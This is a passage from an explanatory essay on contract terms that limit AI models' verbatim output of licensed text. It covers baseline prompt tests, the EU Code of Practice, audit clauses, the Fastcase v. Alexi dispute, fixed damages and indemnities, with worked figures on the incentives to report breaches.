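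The publishers can easily tell whether Anthropic replied and whether it made the change it described, so the agreement is more useful to them than a bare promise to use reasonable efforts. But it sets no word limit and no deadline more precise than "expeditiously", and it gives the publishers no right to inspect the safeguards. It also does not record how well the safeguards worked in January 2025, so the publishers would find it hard to prove that a change had weakened them.

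A licence could include a baseline test for comparison with later versions of the model. Suppose both sides run 3,000 agreed prompts on the day they sign, and 30 of the answers exceed the limit. If a later version exceeds it in 60 answers to the same prompts, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. With only 300 prompts and counts of 3 and 6, chance could easily explain it. The provider should not know all the prompts in advance.

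A later ruling in the case helps show why providers might want to keep such promises. Loeb & Loeb reports that the court allowed a claim that Anthropic profits from users' infringement, because the publishers had alleged that it is paid each time someone requests their lyrics and each time its API produces them. The provider holds the usage and billing records that would show how large those payments are.

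### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a comparable promise for the whole industry. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training text in an infringing way, both in their own products and in models they supply to others. Signatories must also ban infringing uses in their terms, name a contact for rights holders and deal with substantiated complaints within a reasonable time.

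The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Companies with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

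The Code mainly gives licensors a way to complain. It does not set a word count, so a 201-word passage would not by itself show that a signatory had broken its commitment. It covers only infringing output, not passages that are lawful under copyright but exceed a contractual limit. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it gives publishers no such right, so a publisher that wants to see the filter's index still needs a clause in its own licence.

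### Audit clauses, fixed payments and indemnities

Publishing contracts have long allowed authors to have an accountant inspect the publisher's sales records. Often the author pays for the inspection unless it reveals an error above an agreed size. An audit clause for an output limit could work the same way, with the licensor paying unless the auditor finds an unreported breach. The clause should name the records the auditor can see and require the provider to keep them until the audit. Otherwise, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days could agree to an annual audit and have only the last month's logs to show.

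According to Proskauer's account of *Fastcase v. Alexi*, Fastcase licensed its legal database to Alexi in 2021 for "internal research purposes". The licence banned commercial or competing use and publication of the data. At the time, lawyers at Alexi reviewed the memoranda that its software helped to prepare. Fastcase alleges that Alexi later turned this service into a public AI research tool that shows users the full text of court decisions from the database. Anyone with an account could check what the tool displays, but finding out whether Alexi trained its models on the data would require its internal records.

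The parties also disagree about the contract's wording, and the court may have to decide whether training an AI model is internal research and whether showing a decision to a customer counts as publishing it. Court decisions are in the public domain, so Fastcase relies on its contract, rather than copyright, to restrict their use. A licensor could avoid a similar dispute over an output limit by attaching examples of answers that would and would not breach the limit.

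On 18 December 2025 the court refused Alexi's request for an emergency order restoring its access to updated data, because it found the predicted harm too speculative. Ending a licence gives a database company some leverage, since its customers need new court decisions every week. A book publisher gains much less leverage, because the AI company already has the files and may be unable to remove the books from its model.

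A publisher may therefore prefer an agreed payment for each breach, which saves it from proving its losses, but the amount is hard to set. If a long copied passage costs the publisher $50 in lost sales and an audit finds only one breach in a hundred, the provider would have to pay $5,000 for each discovered breach to cover the total harm. That is as much as the reported fee for licensing a HarperCollins title for three years. US courts enforce a fixed payment only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, and English courts refuse one that is out of all proportion to the publisher's legitimate interest. The provider could argue that $5,000 for a $50 loss is a penalty, and the publisher could reply that the loss is hard to measure, which usually makes courts more willing to accept an agreed sum.

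An indemnity is a promise by the provider to pay if someone else makes a claim against the publisher, such as an author who sues because a chatbot has printed her chapter. If nobody makes a claim, the publisher receives nothing, however often the model exceeds the limit. The promise also depends on the provider's ability to pay. Microsoft's legal commitment to its Azure customers is an indemnity, but it protects the customers who use the model rather than the publishers who license their text.

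### Promising a result, a procedure or a payment

These clauses depend on different evidence, and some of them are much easier to check from outside:

| The provider promises | What the licensor can check alone | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A result: no answer contains more than 200 consecutive words of a licensed book | One longer answer proves a breach | Logs or token probabilities, to show how often it happens |
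| A procedure: a filter runs on every product, and the provider answers complaints within 14 days | The date of each reply, and some signs that the filter is working | The filter's index, settings and record of failures |
| A payment: a fixed sum for each confirmed breach | Whether the money arrives | The same evidence as for a result, to find the breaches |

A provider's promise of a result suits a licensor with little access, because the licensor does not have to explain what went wrong, though the provider may insist on an exception for jailbreaks. A promise to follow a procedure is easier for the provider to keep, but the provider could follow the procedure while the model reproduces a book that someone forgot to add to the index.

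A promise to pay has little effect if nobody finds the breaches. The provider is best placed to find them, so the licence could require it to report its own breaches and charge less for those than for the ones the licensor discovers. Suppose the licensor's audits find 5% of breaches, and the provider pays $100 for each breach it reports and $1,000 for each one the licensor finds. The provider would then pay an average of $50 for each breach it hides, which is less than it would pay to report it. For reporting to be cheaper, the licensor would have to find more than 10% of breaches or agree a wider gap between the two payments.
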